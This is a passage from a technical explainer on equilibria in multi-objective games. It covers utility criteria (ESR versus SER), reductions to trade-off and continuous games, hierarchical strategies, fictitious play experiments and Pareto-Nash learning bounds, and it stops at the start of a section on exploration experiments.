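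The theorem assumes quasiconvex utility for every player, but the argument needs it only for the players who use SER. An ESR player never gains by mixing, whatever its utility function, so the applicants can have any preferences. The employer is harder to cover because a preference for balanced talents suggests a utility function that isn't quasiconvex. The athlete in the shared gym has the same kind of preference, and both pure equilibria of that trade-off game fail because the athlete would rather mix.

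### An algorithm for all pure equilibria

Röpke and colleagues use these results in an algorithm that applies the utility functions to every cell, finds all pure equilibria of the trade-off game, and returns them as the pure equilibria of the original game. If the utility functions are quasiconvex, the answer is correct for ESR, SER and any group that uses both. A designer who needs only one equilibrium can stop the search at the first.

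Here is a game with three actions for each player. The row player's vector comes first.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | (1, 3); (0, 4) | (2, 1); (1, 3) | (1, 2); (2, 2) |
| **B** | (1, 2); (1, 3) | (3, 2); (2, 2) | (3, 1); (3, 1) |
| **C** | (2, 1); (2, 2) | (1, 2); (3, 1) | (4, 1); (4, 0) |

The row player's utility function is p₁² + p₂² and the column player's is p₁² + p₁p₂ + p₂². Both are quasiconvex, and they give this trade-off game:

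| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10, 16 | 5, 13 | 5, 12 |
| **B** | 5, 13 | 13, 12 | 10, 13 |
| **C** | 5, 12 | 5, 13 | 17, 16 |

The row player's best response is always to match the column player's action. The column player's best response is also to match when the row player chooses A or C, but when the row player chooses B, the column player gets 13 from A or C and only 12 from B. The algorithm therefore returns (A, A) and (C, C).

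The trade-off game also has a mixed equilibrium, which the algorithm rightly leaves out because it is not an equilibrium under SER. In it, the row player chooses A and C half the time each, while the column player chooses C with probability 5/17 and A otherwise. Under SER, the row player's average vector would be about (1.79, 1.85), with a utility of 6.65, but always choosing A would give it about (1, 2.71), with a utility of 8.32. A general-purpose solver might return this mixed equilibrium, so a designer with SER players should restrict it to pure equilibria.

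Extra objectives add very little computation. They make the payoff vectors longer, so applying the utility functions takes more work, but this step turns each vector into a single number, so the search for equilibria is no larger. With two players and 100 actions each, the utility functions take in 40,000 numbers if there are two objectives and 200,000 if there are ten, but the search uses 20,000 utilities in both cases. By contrast, adding a third player with 100 actions would multiply the number of cells in the payoff table by 100.

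For utility functions that aren't quasiconvex, Röpke and colleagues suggest going through all joint actions and checking each player's best response directly. Each check requires a global optimisation over all of the player's mixtures, which can take a lot of computation. The *Algorithms* page in the documentation of Ramo, a software library for multi-objective games, lists MOQUPS for quasiconvex utility functions and MOSE for any utility functions.

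A designer can save much of this work by building the trade-off game anyway. Every pure SER equilibrium is also a pure equilibrium of that game, so only the game's pure equilibria need the computationally demanding check. The check is much easier if the utility function is concave, because any mixture that no small change can improve is then the best overall.

### A game in which the two criteria share no equilibrium

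Ropke and colleagues also construct a game that has equilibria under each criterion but none that hold under both. Both players receive the same vector in each cell.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| **B** | (0, 1) | (−10, 0) |

They also have the same utility function:

$$u(p_1, p_2) = 0.1\,p_1 + \max(0, p_1)\cdot\max(0, p_2)$$

The first term gives a small reward for the first objective alone. The second is a product, so it rewards having some of both objectives. No single cell has a positive amount of both, so the product is zero in every cell and the trade-off game contains only the small first term:

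| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

A is better than B for each player whatever the other does, so (A, A) is the only equilibrium under ESR. It is worth 0.1 to each player.

Now suppose that both players use SER and one of them always chooses A. If the other chooses A with probability x, the average payoff vector is (x, 1 − x), with the utility

$$0.1x + x(1 - x) = 1.1x - x^2$$

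This is highest at x = 11/20, where it equals 0.3025. Each player would therefore deviate from (A, A) by playing A with probability 11/20 and B with probability 9/20, which triples its utility.

The player who always chooses A has no reason to change. If it chose A with probability y instead, the average vector would be

$$(5.05y - 4.5,\;\; 0.55 - 0.1y)$$

Lowering y from 1 quickly reduces the first component, because both players would then sometimes choose B and receive −10. The second component rises only slightly, so y = 1 is the best response. This gives an SER equilibrium in which one player chooses A and the other mixes, and another with the roles swapped.

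Ropke and colleagues say only that there are at least two SER equilibria. There is a third, in which both players choose A about 90% of the time and each get a utility of about 0.20. None of the three is an equilibrium under ESR, where both players should always choose A.

The reduction fails here because the utility function isn't quasiconvex. An equal mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is worth 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3, while the better of the two vectors is worth only 0.1. (Ropke and colleagues give 0.05 for the better vector, but this slip doesn't affect their conclusion.)

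The mistake would cause problems in either direction. A designer who used the trade-off game for SER players would predict that both choose A, but neither would keep choosing it. A designer who gave the SER solution to ESR players would reduce their utility from 0.1 to 0.055, because 45% of plays would end in (0, 1), which gives them zero utility.

### Checks before relying on the trade-off game

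A designer can avoid these errors by checking six things.

1. The criterion that each player uses. If all players use ESR, any equilibrium of the trade-off game carries over to the original game, whether it is pure, mixed or correlated.
2. The shape of every SER player's utility function. If all of them are linear, every Nash equilibrium carries over. If all of them are quasiconvex, every pure equilibrium does, but mixed ones may fail. In other cases, the designer has to test each proposed equilibrium against all mixtures that an SER player could switch to.
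3. Whether the payoffs are deterministic. Ropke and colleagues point out that their results on pure equilibria depend on this. Mode d in the earlier factory example, which breaches the safety limit in half its runs, is worth 5 under ESR, but its average vector is (10, 3), which is worth 0. If payoffs are random, the designer should enter the expected utility in each cell for an ESR player and the utility of the average vector for an SER player. The equivalence between the criteria then no longer holds, even for pure strategies.
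4. Whether the payoffs cover the whole run. Lin and colleagues define ESR for games with several steps by applying the utility function at each step and adding the results, which for nonlinear functions differs from the utility of the whole run. To use the trade-off game for whole runs, the designer has to treat each complete policy as one action. An agent with ten states and four actions in each already has more than a million deterministic policies.
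5. Whether the utility functions are final. Lin and colleagues note that an equilibrium for one utility function may not survive a change to another, as with the two sets of weights in the commuting game. If the designer has kept the vectors, rebuilding the trade-off game is cheap. If nobody knows the weights, the designer needs methods that work for many weighted sums at once.
6. How accurate the payoffs are. If a designer estimates them from simulations, a threshold can turn a small error into a large one. With a safety limit of 5, an estimate of 4.9 instead of 5.1 removes the cell's whole utility and may create or eliminate an equilibrium. The designer should repeat the calculation with slightly different payoffs to see whether the same equilibria remain.

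## Reducing the game to one with continuous strategies

The trade-off game is misleading for SER players because a solver for finite games calculates the value of a mixed strategy by averaging the utilities of single cells. Another reduction avoids this by treating each mixed strategy as a single choice, with its SER utility already calculated. Since there are infinitely many mixed strategies, the result is a continuous game, in which each player chooses from a compact (here, closed and bounded) set and utilities are continuous. Each player still receives a single number, so solvers for continuous games apply.

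### Turning mixed strategies into single choices

Ropke and colleagues used this reduction to prove their existence theorem for quasiconcave utility. Röpke, Groenland and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games*, developed it into a general link between vector games and continuous games. The players stay the same. Player i's strategy set becomes the set of all its mixed strategies, and its utility in the new game is its SER utility in the old one:

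$$v_i(s) = u_i\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{p}_i(s)]\big)$$

Both players in the 2×2 game that has no SER equilibrium have the utility function p₁² + p₂². In the continuous version, the row player picks a number p between 0 and 1, its probability of choosing A, and the column player picks q in the same way. Choosing p = 1/2 is then a single move, like setting a price.

The designer doesn't have to list the infinitely many strategies, because a formula gives the utility of each. A player with 100 actions picks 99 probabilities, which determine the last one. Players who use ESR fit into the same game, with their expected utility as $v_i$. Röpke and colleagues point out that the construction also works for a single agent. A designer who knows the agent's utility function could use algorithms for continuous action spaces.

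An SER player's utility function has to be continuous, which excludes pass marks and hard safety limits.

### Pure strategy equivalence

Röpke and colleagues call a continuous game and an MONFG pure strategy equivalent if they meet three conditions:

- Each player in one game corresponds to exactly one player in the other.
- Each pure strategy in the continuous game corresponds to exactly one mixed strategy in the MONFG, and the correspondence is continuous in both directions.
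- Corresponding joint strategies give corresponding players the same utility.

In the construction above, the two games have identical strategy sets, and any deviation brings a player the same gain in both. A pure equilibrium of the continuous game is therefore an SER equilibrium of the MONFG, and vice versa.

The reduction gives another explanation of why an SER game can lack an equilibrium. Glicksberg proved in 1952 that every continuous game has an equilibrium if players may mix, but it may have no pure equilibrium, and only pure equilibria correspond to SER equilibria. *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (2025) lists other classical results that the reduction lets a designer apply to vector games. For example, Rosen proved in 1965 that a continuous game has only one pure equilibrium if it satisfies a condition called diagonal strict concavity. Roughly, each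 player's utility must curve downwards in its own choice strongly enough to outweigh the players' effects on each other. A designer who can verify this condition doesn't have to worry about which equilibrium the agents will reach.

### From a continuous game to a vector game

The link also works in the other direction. Röpke and colleagues prove that every continuous game whose strategy sets are convex subsets of Euclidean space has a pure strategy equivalent MONFG. They build it from an identity game, in which the payoff vector is the joint strategy itself. With two players and two actions, both players receive the following vectors:

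| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| **B** | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

The first two components record the row player's action and the last two the column player's. Suppose the row player chooses A half the time and the column player chooses A a third of the time. The average payoff vector is then

$$\tfrac16(1,0,1,0) + \tfrac13(1,0,0,1) + \tfrac16(0,1,1,0) + \tfrac13(0,1,0,1) = \big(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \tfrac23\big)$$

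which lists the two players' mixed strategies. Under SER, each player's utility function acts on this average, so it can translate the probabilities back into the strategies of the continuous game and apply that game's utility function.

For example, a firm that can charge any price from 1 to 30 becomes a player with two actions. Choosing the first action with probability δ represents a price of 1 + 29δ. A strategy set with k dimensions requires k + 1 actions.

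This direction is less practical because the designer has to find a correspondence between each strategy set and a set of mixed strategies. Röpke and colleagues offer a standard method that maps one set to the other through a ball, but it may need a numerical search for every point. They warn that the resulting functions may be too slow to compute for some applications. The objectives also lose their usual meaning, because the components of the payoff vector are probabilities.

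A continuous game can have more than one equivalent MONFG, and some are easier to work with. Röpke and colleagues give the example of two players who each choose a number from 0 to 3 and both receive the sum. The identity game represents this with four objectives. A simpler MONFG uses only two, each worth 0 or 3 depending on a different player's action, and each player's utility is the sum of the two.

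### Randomising over mixed strategies

Players in a continuous game may also mix, which means drawing their pure strategy at random. Since each pure strategy stands for a mixed strategy of the MONFG, a player who mixes draws one mixed strategy, keeps it, and draws actions from it. Röpke and colleagues call this a hierarchical strategy. They value it by computing the SER utility for each combination of mixed strategies that the players might draw, and then averaging these utilities.

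In ordinary games, two rounds of randomising are equivalent to one, because multiplying the probabilities gives a single mixed strategy with the same expected payoff. Röpke and colleagues show that this equivalence fails under SER. In their example, both players have the utility function p₁² + p₂² and receive the same payoff vector.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| **B** | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |

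Suppose the column player always chooses A. If the row player tosses a fair coin once to choose between A and B and then plays that action in every round, its average payoff is either (3, 1) or (1, 3). Both are worth 10, so this hierarchical strategy is worth 10. If the row player instead tosses the coin in every round, its average payoff is (2, 2), which is worth only 8.

With the product p₁ · p₂, by contrast, mixing in every round is worth 4 and committing is worth 3. More generally, a player with a concave utility function never needs a hierarchical strategy, because mixing in every round with the same overall probabilities does at least as well.

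A Nash equilibrium is not guaranteed under SER, but Röpke and colleagues prove that every MONFG with continuous utility functions has a hierarchical Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by switching to another hierarchical strategy. They convert the MONFG into a continuous game, apply Glicksberg's theorem to obtain a mixed equilibrium, and translate that equilibrium back to the MONFG.

### An equilibrium for the game that had none

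In the 2×2 game without an SER equilibrium, let each player toss a fair coin once and commit to A or B. Each player then gets a utility of 4 or 1 with equal probability, so the expected utility is 2.5.

To see that nobody gains by deviating, suppose the column player commits by coin toss and the row player chooses A with probability p in every round. If the column player's coin selected A, the row player's average payoff is (2p, 1 − p), and if it selected B, it is (p, 2 − 2p). The row player's expected utility is

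$$\tfrac12\big[4p^2 + (1-p)^2\big] + \tfrac12\big[p^2 + 4(1-p)^2\big] = 2.5\,p^2 + 2.5\,(1-p)^2$$

This is 2.5 at p = 0 and p = 1 and lower everywhere in between, falling to 1.25 at p = 1/2. Committing to A, committing to B, and tossing a coin to decide which to commit to are all best responses, and the same holds for the column player.

These are the probabilities and utilities of the ESR equilibrium. A hierarchical strategy that selects only single actions has the same value as the corresponding mixed strategy in the trade-off game, because each committed outcome is a single cell. In this example, the finite solver's answer is also correct for SER players, provided they draw their actions once instead of in every round.

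The same reasoning applies to any game in which all utility functions are convex, meaning that a mixture of vectors is never worth more than the average of their utilities under the same weights. If a player's opponents have each committed to a single action, its expected utility is a convex function of its own mixed strategy, so some single action is always a best response. Every equilibrium of the trade-off game therefore becomes a hierarchical equilibrium if the players draw their actions once and keep them. When SER players have convex utility functions, a designer can find a hierarchical equilibrium with a finite solver and doesn't need a continuous one.

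The (Im)balancing act game shows that this can also work when one player prefers balance. The mixed equilibrium of its trade-off game becomes a hierarchical one if the row player tosses its coin once and then always plays the action it picked, L or R. The column player still can't gain by mixing, because it doesn't know which way the coin fell.

### When commitment is realistic

Once the coins have landed in the 2×2 game, one player has a utility of 1 and could raise it to 4 by switching. The equilibrium therefore holds only if players can't revise their strategies once they start seeing results. Röpke and colleagues suggest hierarchical strategies for agents that choose a strategy and then follow it for some time without adjusting it. Their example is bidders who each submit one mixed strategy to an automated auctioneer, which then holds several rounds of auctions without further input.

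An AI agent whose developer freezes its policy between updates could meet this condition, but an agent that keeps learning during deployment would not. A player's opponents must also not find out which strategy the player has drawn. Röpke (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems*, describes a different arrangement, in which one agent announces its commitment and the other responds. In the 2×2 game, a column player who knew that the row player had committed to A would choose B.

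The hierarchical criterion also has to match what users want. It applies SER within each period of commitment and ESR across periods, which suits someone with a monthly budget who cares about each month separately. Someone who cares only about the average over all months does not benefit from the coin toss, because the months average out to an ordinary mixture. For such players, the 2×2 game still has no stable outcome.

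Because a hierarchical strategy is a gamble over average vectors, the designer also has to ask users about gambles, as under ESR.

A stable commitment can still be unsafe. In the earlier game between a factory and its supplier, the factory wanted as much output as possible while keeping its average safety at 5 or more. Its utility function is discontinuous, so the theorem doesn't apply, but a hierarchical equilibrium still exists. Each player commits to a fair coin toss, the factory to choose between running carefully and running fast, and the supplier to choose between being quiet and being busy. In a quarter of all periods, the factory runs fast while the supplier is busy, and safety stays at 4 for the entire period.

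### Multi-objective fictitious play

Fictitious play is a classic method for learning an equilibrium by repetition. Each player assumes that the opponent's past frequencies of play are its strategy and responds as well as possible. Röpke and colleagues adapt the method to vector games with two players. Both players start with no history and then repeat these steps:

1. Divide the number of times the opponent has chosen each action by the number of rounds, to estimate the opponent's mixed strategy.
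2. Find a mixed strategy that maximises $u_i(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{p}_i])$ against this estimate.
3. Draw an action from that strategy.
4. Add the opponent's action to the counts.

After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm returns the players' latest best responses.

Only step 2 differs from the ordinary version, in which a player picks its best single action. Under SER, this is guaranteed to work only for quasiconvex utility, so in other cases the algorithm has to search all mixtures of actions. The utility may have several peaks, and a method that improves the strategy in small steps can stop at a peak that isn't the highest. Röpke and colleagues therefore call for a global optimiser in general, though a local one is enough for some utility functions or when an approximate best response will do.

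The method needs less memory than an earlier version of fictitious play for continuous games, because it keeps one counter per action instead of storing every past strategy. But an opponent who commits to an action for a long period can produce the same counts as one who mixes in every round, so the algorithm can't learn hierarchical equilibria in which players actually randomise over strategies.

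In the 2×2 game, each player's best response is always A or B, and it changes when the opponent's frequency of A crosses 1/2, exactly as in the trade-off game. The two utilities in every cell of the trade-off game sum to 5, so it is equivalent to a zero-sum game, where the frequencies in fictitious play are known to converge. Here they approach one half for each action, which matches the coin tosses in the hierarchical equilibrium. However, the best responses keep switching, and the algorithm returns the last pair of single actions it computed, which is not stable.

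### A polynomial game

Röpke and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a zero-sum game in which each player picks a number between −1 and 1. If the first player picks x and the second picks y, the first player's utility is

$$v_1(x, y) = 2xy^2 - x^2 - y$$

and the second player's is $-v_1$. The equilibrium can be worked out by hand. For a given y, the first player's utility is highest at x = y². For a given x of at least 1/4, the second player's is highest at y = 1/(4x). Both conditions hold only if y³ = 1/4, which gives y ≈ 0.630 and x ≈ 0.397.

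To turn this game into an MONFG, Röpke and colleagues gave each player two actions, one for each end of the interval. The probability with which a player chooses the upper end determines that player's number, so at the equilibrium the first player chooses it with probability 0.70 and the second with probability 0.81. They ran 1,000 trials of 200 iterations each. On average, the players had roughly reached the equilibrium after about 100 iterations and kept getting closer to it.

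Even this small game can trap a local optimiser. Suppose the second player has only seen the first player choose the lower end, and so believes that x = −1. Its utility is then 1 + y + 2y², which has a peak of 2 at y = −1 and a higher peak of 4 at y = 1. A local search that starts below y = −1/4 moves to y = −1 and stops there.

### Two firms setting prices

The second experiment uses a Bertrand price game, an economic model in which firms compete by setting prices. Two firms sell different goods that each cost 1 to produce. Some customers want only the first firm's good and some want only the second's. A third group buys both and shifts its spending towards the cheaper one.

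With the chosen parameters, the game has two equilibria that differ in which firm charges the lower price. In each, the cheaper firm charges 2.168 and earns 724.337, while the other charges 25.157 and earns 608.981. The demand formulas imply that about 668 of the cheaper firm's profit comes from the shared customers, and about 600 of the other firm's profit comes from customers who want only its good.

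The original game allows any positive price, so its strategy sets aren't compact and the equivalence theorem doesn't apply. Röpke and colleagues approximated it by limiting prices to between 1 and 30, a range that contains both equilibria. They again ran 1,000 trials of 200 iterations. The firms changed prices sharply at first and settled on one of the two equilibria after about 150 iterations. Random draws early in the run mostly determined which one. A designer who prefers a particular equilibrium can't count on this algorithm to find it.

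Röpke and colleagues then raised the minimum price to 4. In every trial, both firms quickly settled on a price of 22.987 and earned 673.38 each. This is an equilibrium of the restricted game but not of the original one. If one firm kept its price at 22.987, the other could earn about 724 by lowering its own to 2.168. In the restricted game, it can only lower its price to 4, which would earn it about 637, so it has no reason to undercut its rival.

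They note that this artificial outcome has a higher total profit (1,346.754 against 1,333.318) and a higher minimum profit than the real equilibria, and describe it as having greater social welfare. But that measure includes only the firms' profits. Customers pay about 23 for both goods, whereas in either real equilibrium they could buy one of them for about 2.17.

A designer who starts from an MONFG doesn't need to restrict the sets of mixed strategies, since they are already compact. But the same error can occur if the designer leaves out strategies to save computation, for example by letting a solver consider only probabilities in steps of 0.1. The trade-off game is the coarsest such grid, because it keeps only single actions. The designer needs to check any solution of a restricted game against the full set of strategies.

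### Other solvers for continuous games

The reduction shows where equilibria are but doesn't make them easy to compute. Fictitious play may not converge in games that aren't zero-sum. Finding hierarchical equilibria requires searching an infinite-dimensional space of probability distributions on a continuous set. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) calls this computation prohibitive in general and focuses on concave games, in which each player's utility is concave in its own choice. An MONFG under SER becomes a concave game if every utility function is concave, like the minimum or the loss-averse sum. If the utility function is the product and average payoffs are always positive, the designer can replace it with ln p₁ + ln p₂, which is concave and ranks average vectors in the same order.

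Oracle algorithms suit hierarchical equilibria because they build up a small set of strategies and mix over it. They solve a finite game restricted to a few strategies per player, find each player's best response from the full set, add it to the restricted game, and repeat until no new strategy helps. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) proves that, in two-player zero-sum games, this process finds a joint strategy in finitely many iterations from which no player can gain more than a chosen tolerance by deviating. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) extends the method to any number of players with arbitrary continuous utilities.

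If each player in the 2×2 game starts with only A, the column player's best response is B, so the algorithm adds B to that player's set. In the enlarged game, the column player chooses B, and the row player's best response is also B. Once both players have both actions, the restricted game is the trade-off game, and its solution is for each player to toss a fair coin. No mixed strategy does better against these coin tosses, so the algorithm stops. In larger games, each new best response requires a global search, and each restricted game is a finite game that may be hard to solve.

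Recent solvers are faster but guarantee less, or apply to fewer games. *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek, 2026) extends an algorithm for zero-sum games to games with any number of players and smooth utilities. The algorithm starts in a corner of the strategy space and adjusts one coordinate at a time, following a path that maintains the first-order equilibrium conditions for the earlier coordinates and backtracking when necessary. On the polynomial game, it took 13 milliseconds on a laptop to find (0.394, 0.632), close to the exact equilibrium.

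The algorithm finds a first-order equilibrium, where the slope of each player's utility isn't positive in any direction the player can move. With concave utilities, this is also a Nash equilibrium. The loss-averse sum SFELLA is concave and smooth, so it suits this solver well. With other utility functions, the result may be useless. In the 2×2 game, if the coordinates are the players' probabilities of choosing A, the algorithm starts with both players choosing B. Small changes make each of them worse off, so it stops immediately, although the column player could raise its utility from 1 to 4 by switching to A. Kosohorská and colleagues suggest using the result as a starting point and checking whether each player is making a best response. They also report that deciding whether a continuous game has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard, even for two-player zero-sum games, so a quick general test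 for SER equilibria is unlikely.

Games with many actions raise a further problem because their strategy spaces have many dimensions. *DiffNash* (Wang, Satish and colleagues, 2026) represents each player's mixed strategy with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into samples from a complicated distribution. In each round, the method increases the probability of choices that do well against the opponent's current strategy. In a game where two firms set production levels in 30 markets, it moved towards the equilibrium much faster than a diffusion-based version of fictitious play, which made little progress in 600 iterations. It is mainly for two-player zero-sum games and isn't guaranteed to converge in others, and vector games are rarely zero-sum after the reduction.

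Wang and colleagues judge solutions by the Nash gap, the total players could gain if each switched to a best response while the others kept their strategies. It is zero only at an equilibrium. In the 2×2 game, the gap is 3 when both players choose B, 2.25 when both mix equally in every round, and 0 when both commit by coin toss. Wang and colleagues find that calculating the gap in every iteration of a large game takes too much computation, because finding each best response is a global optimisation problem. A designer can still calculate it once, for the final answer, to reject false equilibria like the price of 22.987.

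## Finding equilibria when preferences are unknown

Both reductions above need every player's utility function. Engineers training two traffic controllers may not have these functions, because they don't know how much weight the city will give fairness relative to throughput at rush hour. They can still look for joint policies that meet a definition of stability that doesn't use weights. They can also collect enough data during training to compute an equilibrium quickly once someone supplies the weights. Lin and colleagues develop both approaches for games with many steps.

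### Stability without a utility function

In a multi-objective Markov game, the players act over H steps. At each step, the current state and everyone's actions determine each player's reward vector and the probability of each possible next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. A player's value vector is its expected total reward on each objective.

A joint policy is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium if no player can change only its own policy and reach a value vector that Pareto-dominates its current one. The designer can check this without weights by comparing vectors one objective at a time.

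In the earlier traffic example, a controller that favours the main road gets (10, 2) for throughput and fairness if its neighbour does the same, and (6, 2) if the neighbour splits its green time evenly. A controller that splits evenly gets (7, 6) either way. The game has two Pareto-Nash equilibria in pure strategies, one where both controllers favour the main road and one where both split evenly. If only one favours the main road, it gets (6, 2) and could get (7, 6) by splitting evenly, so that outcome is not an equilibrium.

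Mixed strategies add many more equilibria. If the neighbour favours the main road with probability q, a controller that also favours it gets an average payoff of (6 + 4q, 2). For q above 1/4, this is more throughput but less fairness than splitting evenly gives, so neither option dominates the other, and no mixture of the two dominates another. Any joint strategy in which both controllers favour the main road with probability above 1/4 is therefore a Pareto-Nash equilibrium.

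At q = 1/4, favouring the main road gives (7, 2). Splitting evenly gives (7, 6), which has the same throughput but is fairer. Lin and colleagues define a weak Pareto-Nash equilibrium for such cases. It rules out only deviations that improve every objective at once, so a controller facing this neighbour may still favour the main road. Every Pareto-Nash equilibrium is also a weak one.

### The link to weighted sums

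Suppose each player i has a weight vector, and let Λ be the list of these vectors. Replacing every reward vector with its weighted sum turns the game G into an ordinary Markov game, G_Λ. Lin and colleagues prove that the Pareto-Nash equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of these games when every weight is strictly positive:

$$\text{PNE}(G) = \bigcup_{\Lambda > 0} \text{NE}(G_\Lambda)$$

Any Nash equilibrium of a game with positive weights is also a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. If a player could deviate to a dominating value vector, it would gain on at least one objective and lose on none, so its weighted sum would rise, which is impossible at a Nash equilibrium. A Pareto-Nash equilibrium therefore always exists, because the designer can pick any positive weights and find a Nash equilibrium by working backwards from the last step, solving a finite game in each state.

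For the other direction, we need to find suitable weights for a given Pareto-Nash equilibrium. If the other players' policies are fixed, the value vectors that one player can reach in a one-shot game are the weighted averages of finitely many vectors, so they form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. It is less obvious that the same holds over several steps, because probabilities multiply. If a reward requires the same choice at two successive steps, and the player makes that choice with probabilities p and p′, the reward is weighted by pp′, which is not linear in the policy.

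Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by describing a policy through its occupancy measure. This is the list of probabilities θ_h(s, a) that the player is in state s at step h and takes action a. These probabilities can't be negative, and they have to match the starting state. The probability of being in a state must also equal the probability of arriving there from the previous step:

$$\sum_{a} \theta_{h+1}(s', a) = \sum_{s,\,a} \theta_h(s, a)\, P_h(s' \mid s, a)$$

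Here P_h gives the probabilities of the next state, averaged over the other players' fixed policies. All these conditions are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope. Each one also corresponds to a policy, which the designer can recover by dividing θ_h(s, a) by the total probability of state s at step h. The value vector is linear in θ:

$$\mathbf{V} = \sum_{h,\,s,\,a} \theta_h(s, a)\, \mathbf{r}_h(s, a)$$

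A linear map turns a polytope into another polytope, so the reachable value vectors form a polytope too.

At a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, no point of this polytope dominates the player's value vector. By a classical result, there are then strictly positive weights for which no point of the polytope has a higher weighted sum than that vector. The player's policy is therefore a best response under those weights, and repeating the argument for every player completes the proof.

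The polytope's flat sides are essential. On a disc of radius 1 around the origin, no point dominates (1, 0), but only the weights (1, 0) select it. The edge is vertical there, so any positive weight on the second objective gives a higher score to a point slightly higher up. Each side of a polytope has a fixed slope, so an undominated point can still be selected when the second objective has a small enough positive weight.

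If some weights may be zero, the same construction gives exactly the weak equilibria. The traffic example shows the difference. With weight w on throughput and 1 − w on fairness, favouring the main road is at least as good as splitting evenly if

$$w \ge \frac{4}{3 + 4q}$$

If both controllers favour the main road half the time, w = 0.8 makes each indifferent, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium of that weighted game. At q = 1/4, indifference requires w = 1, which leaves no weight for fairness.

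### Measuring the distance from an equilibrium

For a given set of weights, the Nash gap is here the most that any single player could gain by deviating. Lin and colleagues wanted a similar measure that doesn't depend on the weights. Write $d_{k,i}$ for player k's gain on objective i from a deviation π′. Their measure, the weak Pareto-Nash gap, is

$$\text{WPNG}(\pi) = \max_{k}\, \max_{\pi'_k}\, \min_{i}\, d_{k,i}$$

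The gap is the largest amount by which some player could improve all of its objectives at once. If one traffic controller favours the main road while the other splits evenly, the first could gain 1 in throughput and 4 in fairness, so the gap is 1, the smaller of the two gains.

The gap is zero exactly at the weak equilibria, so it can't show which of them are full Pareto-Nash equilibria. Suppose a single player chooses between the payoffs (0, 0) and (1, 0). The second option dominates the first, so choosing (0, 0) is not a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, but the gap there is zero because no deviation improves the second objective. Restricting the measure to strictly positive weights doesn't help, because switching gains only w when the first objective has weight w, and w can be arbitrarily close to zero.

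If the designer knows the game's rewards and transitions, one linear program per player computes the gap. Another linear program tests for a full Pareto-Nash equilibrium by maximising the player's total gain while keeping every objective at its current level or higher. In the example, this program finds a gain of 1, so (0, 0) is not a full Pareto-Nash equilibrium.

For any set of weights, the weak gap is at most the Nash gap, because the smallest of several gains is at most their weighted average. An approximate Nash equilibrium of any weighted game therefore approximates a weak Pareto-Nash equilibrium at least as well.

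A small weak gap does not guarantee a small Nash gap for every choice of weights. When both controllers favour the main road, the weak gap is zero. But if the city turns out to weight throughput and fairness equally, each controller gets 6 and could get 6.5 by splitting its time evenly. Once the weights are known, the designer should check the Nash gap for those weights.

### Learning with known weights

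In practice, the designer often has to learn the rewards and transitions from experience. If the weights are known, any learning method for ordinary Markov games applies to the weighted rewards. Lin and colleagues adapt one called optimistic Nash value iteration. Each episode has four steps:

1. Estimate the game from the data so far, adding a bonus to the value of joint actions that the players have rarely tried.
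2. Work backwards from the last step, finding a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game in each state.
3. Calculate a pessimistic value for the same policy by subtracting the bonus. The largest difference between a player's two values is, with high probability, an upper bound on the policy's Nash gap.
4. Play the policy and record the results.

At the end, the algorithm returns the policy with the smallest upper bound. Let S be the number of states and A the number of joint actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy has a Nash gap of at most ε if the number of episodes T satisfies

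$$T \ge \frac{450\, H^4 S^2 A\, L}{\epsilon^2}$$

where L is a logarithmic term that also depends on the numbers of players and objectives.

This guarantee requires a very large number of episodes even for small games. Suppose a game has two players, two actions each, two objectives, ten states and ten steps, with a total reward of at most 10 on each objective. The formula then requires about 69 billion episodes to get within 1 of an equilibrium with 95% probability. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a real run may need far fewer.

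### Learning before the weights are known

Repeating this procedure for every set of weights would waste data, because the rewards and transitions don't depend on anyone's preferences. Lin and colleagues therefore separate learning about the game from solving it.

In the first phase, the players ignore their actual rewards and all receive the same exploration reward, which is high where estimates of rewards or transitions are still uncertain. Because they share this reward, a central planner can treat them as one agent and choose the joint action expected to reduce uncertainty most. A Nash equilibrium of this exploration game would not be enough, since the players could get stuck at one that explores poorly.

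In the second phase, someone supplies weights, and the algorithm computes a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game with those weights. It needs no new data, even if the weights change repeatedly.

One dataset is enough for all weights because if every component of every reward estimate is accurate to within some margin, so is every weighted average of the components. Suppose each policy's weighted value in the learned game is within η of its value in the real game. At an equilibrium of the learned game, no player can gain by deviating in that game. In the real game, a player can therefore gain at most 2η by deviating, since the values of the two policies being compared can each be off by up to η.

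The first phase needs a number of episodes proportional to H⁴S²A/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. The rate would be the same if a single set of weights were known in advance. With high probability, the guarantee holds for all weights at once, including any chosen after seeing the data.

Both procedures have three practical limits. A central learner must choose the joint actions and observe everyone's reward vectors, which is unrealistic when competing companies own the agents. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of players. Finally, the bounds cover only the amount of data needed, because Lin and colleagues assume a solver that finds exact Nash equilibria, which are hard to compute even in one-shot games with two players. In the second phase, a solver with an error of α adds α to the final Nash gap.

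The procedure also doesn't give the designer a complete list of equilibria. When a weighted game has several, the solver may return only one.

### Experiments on exploration

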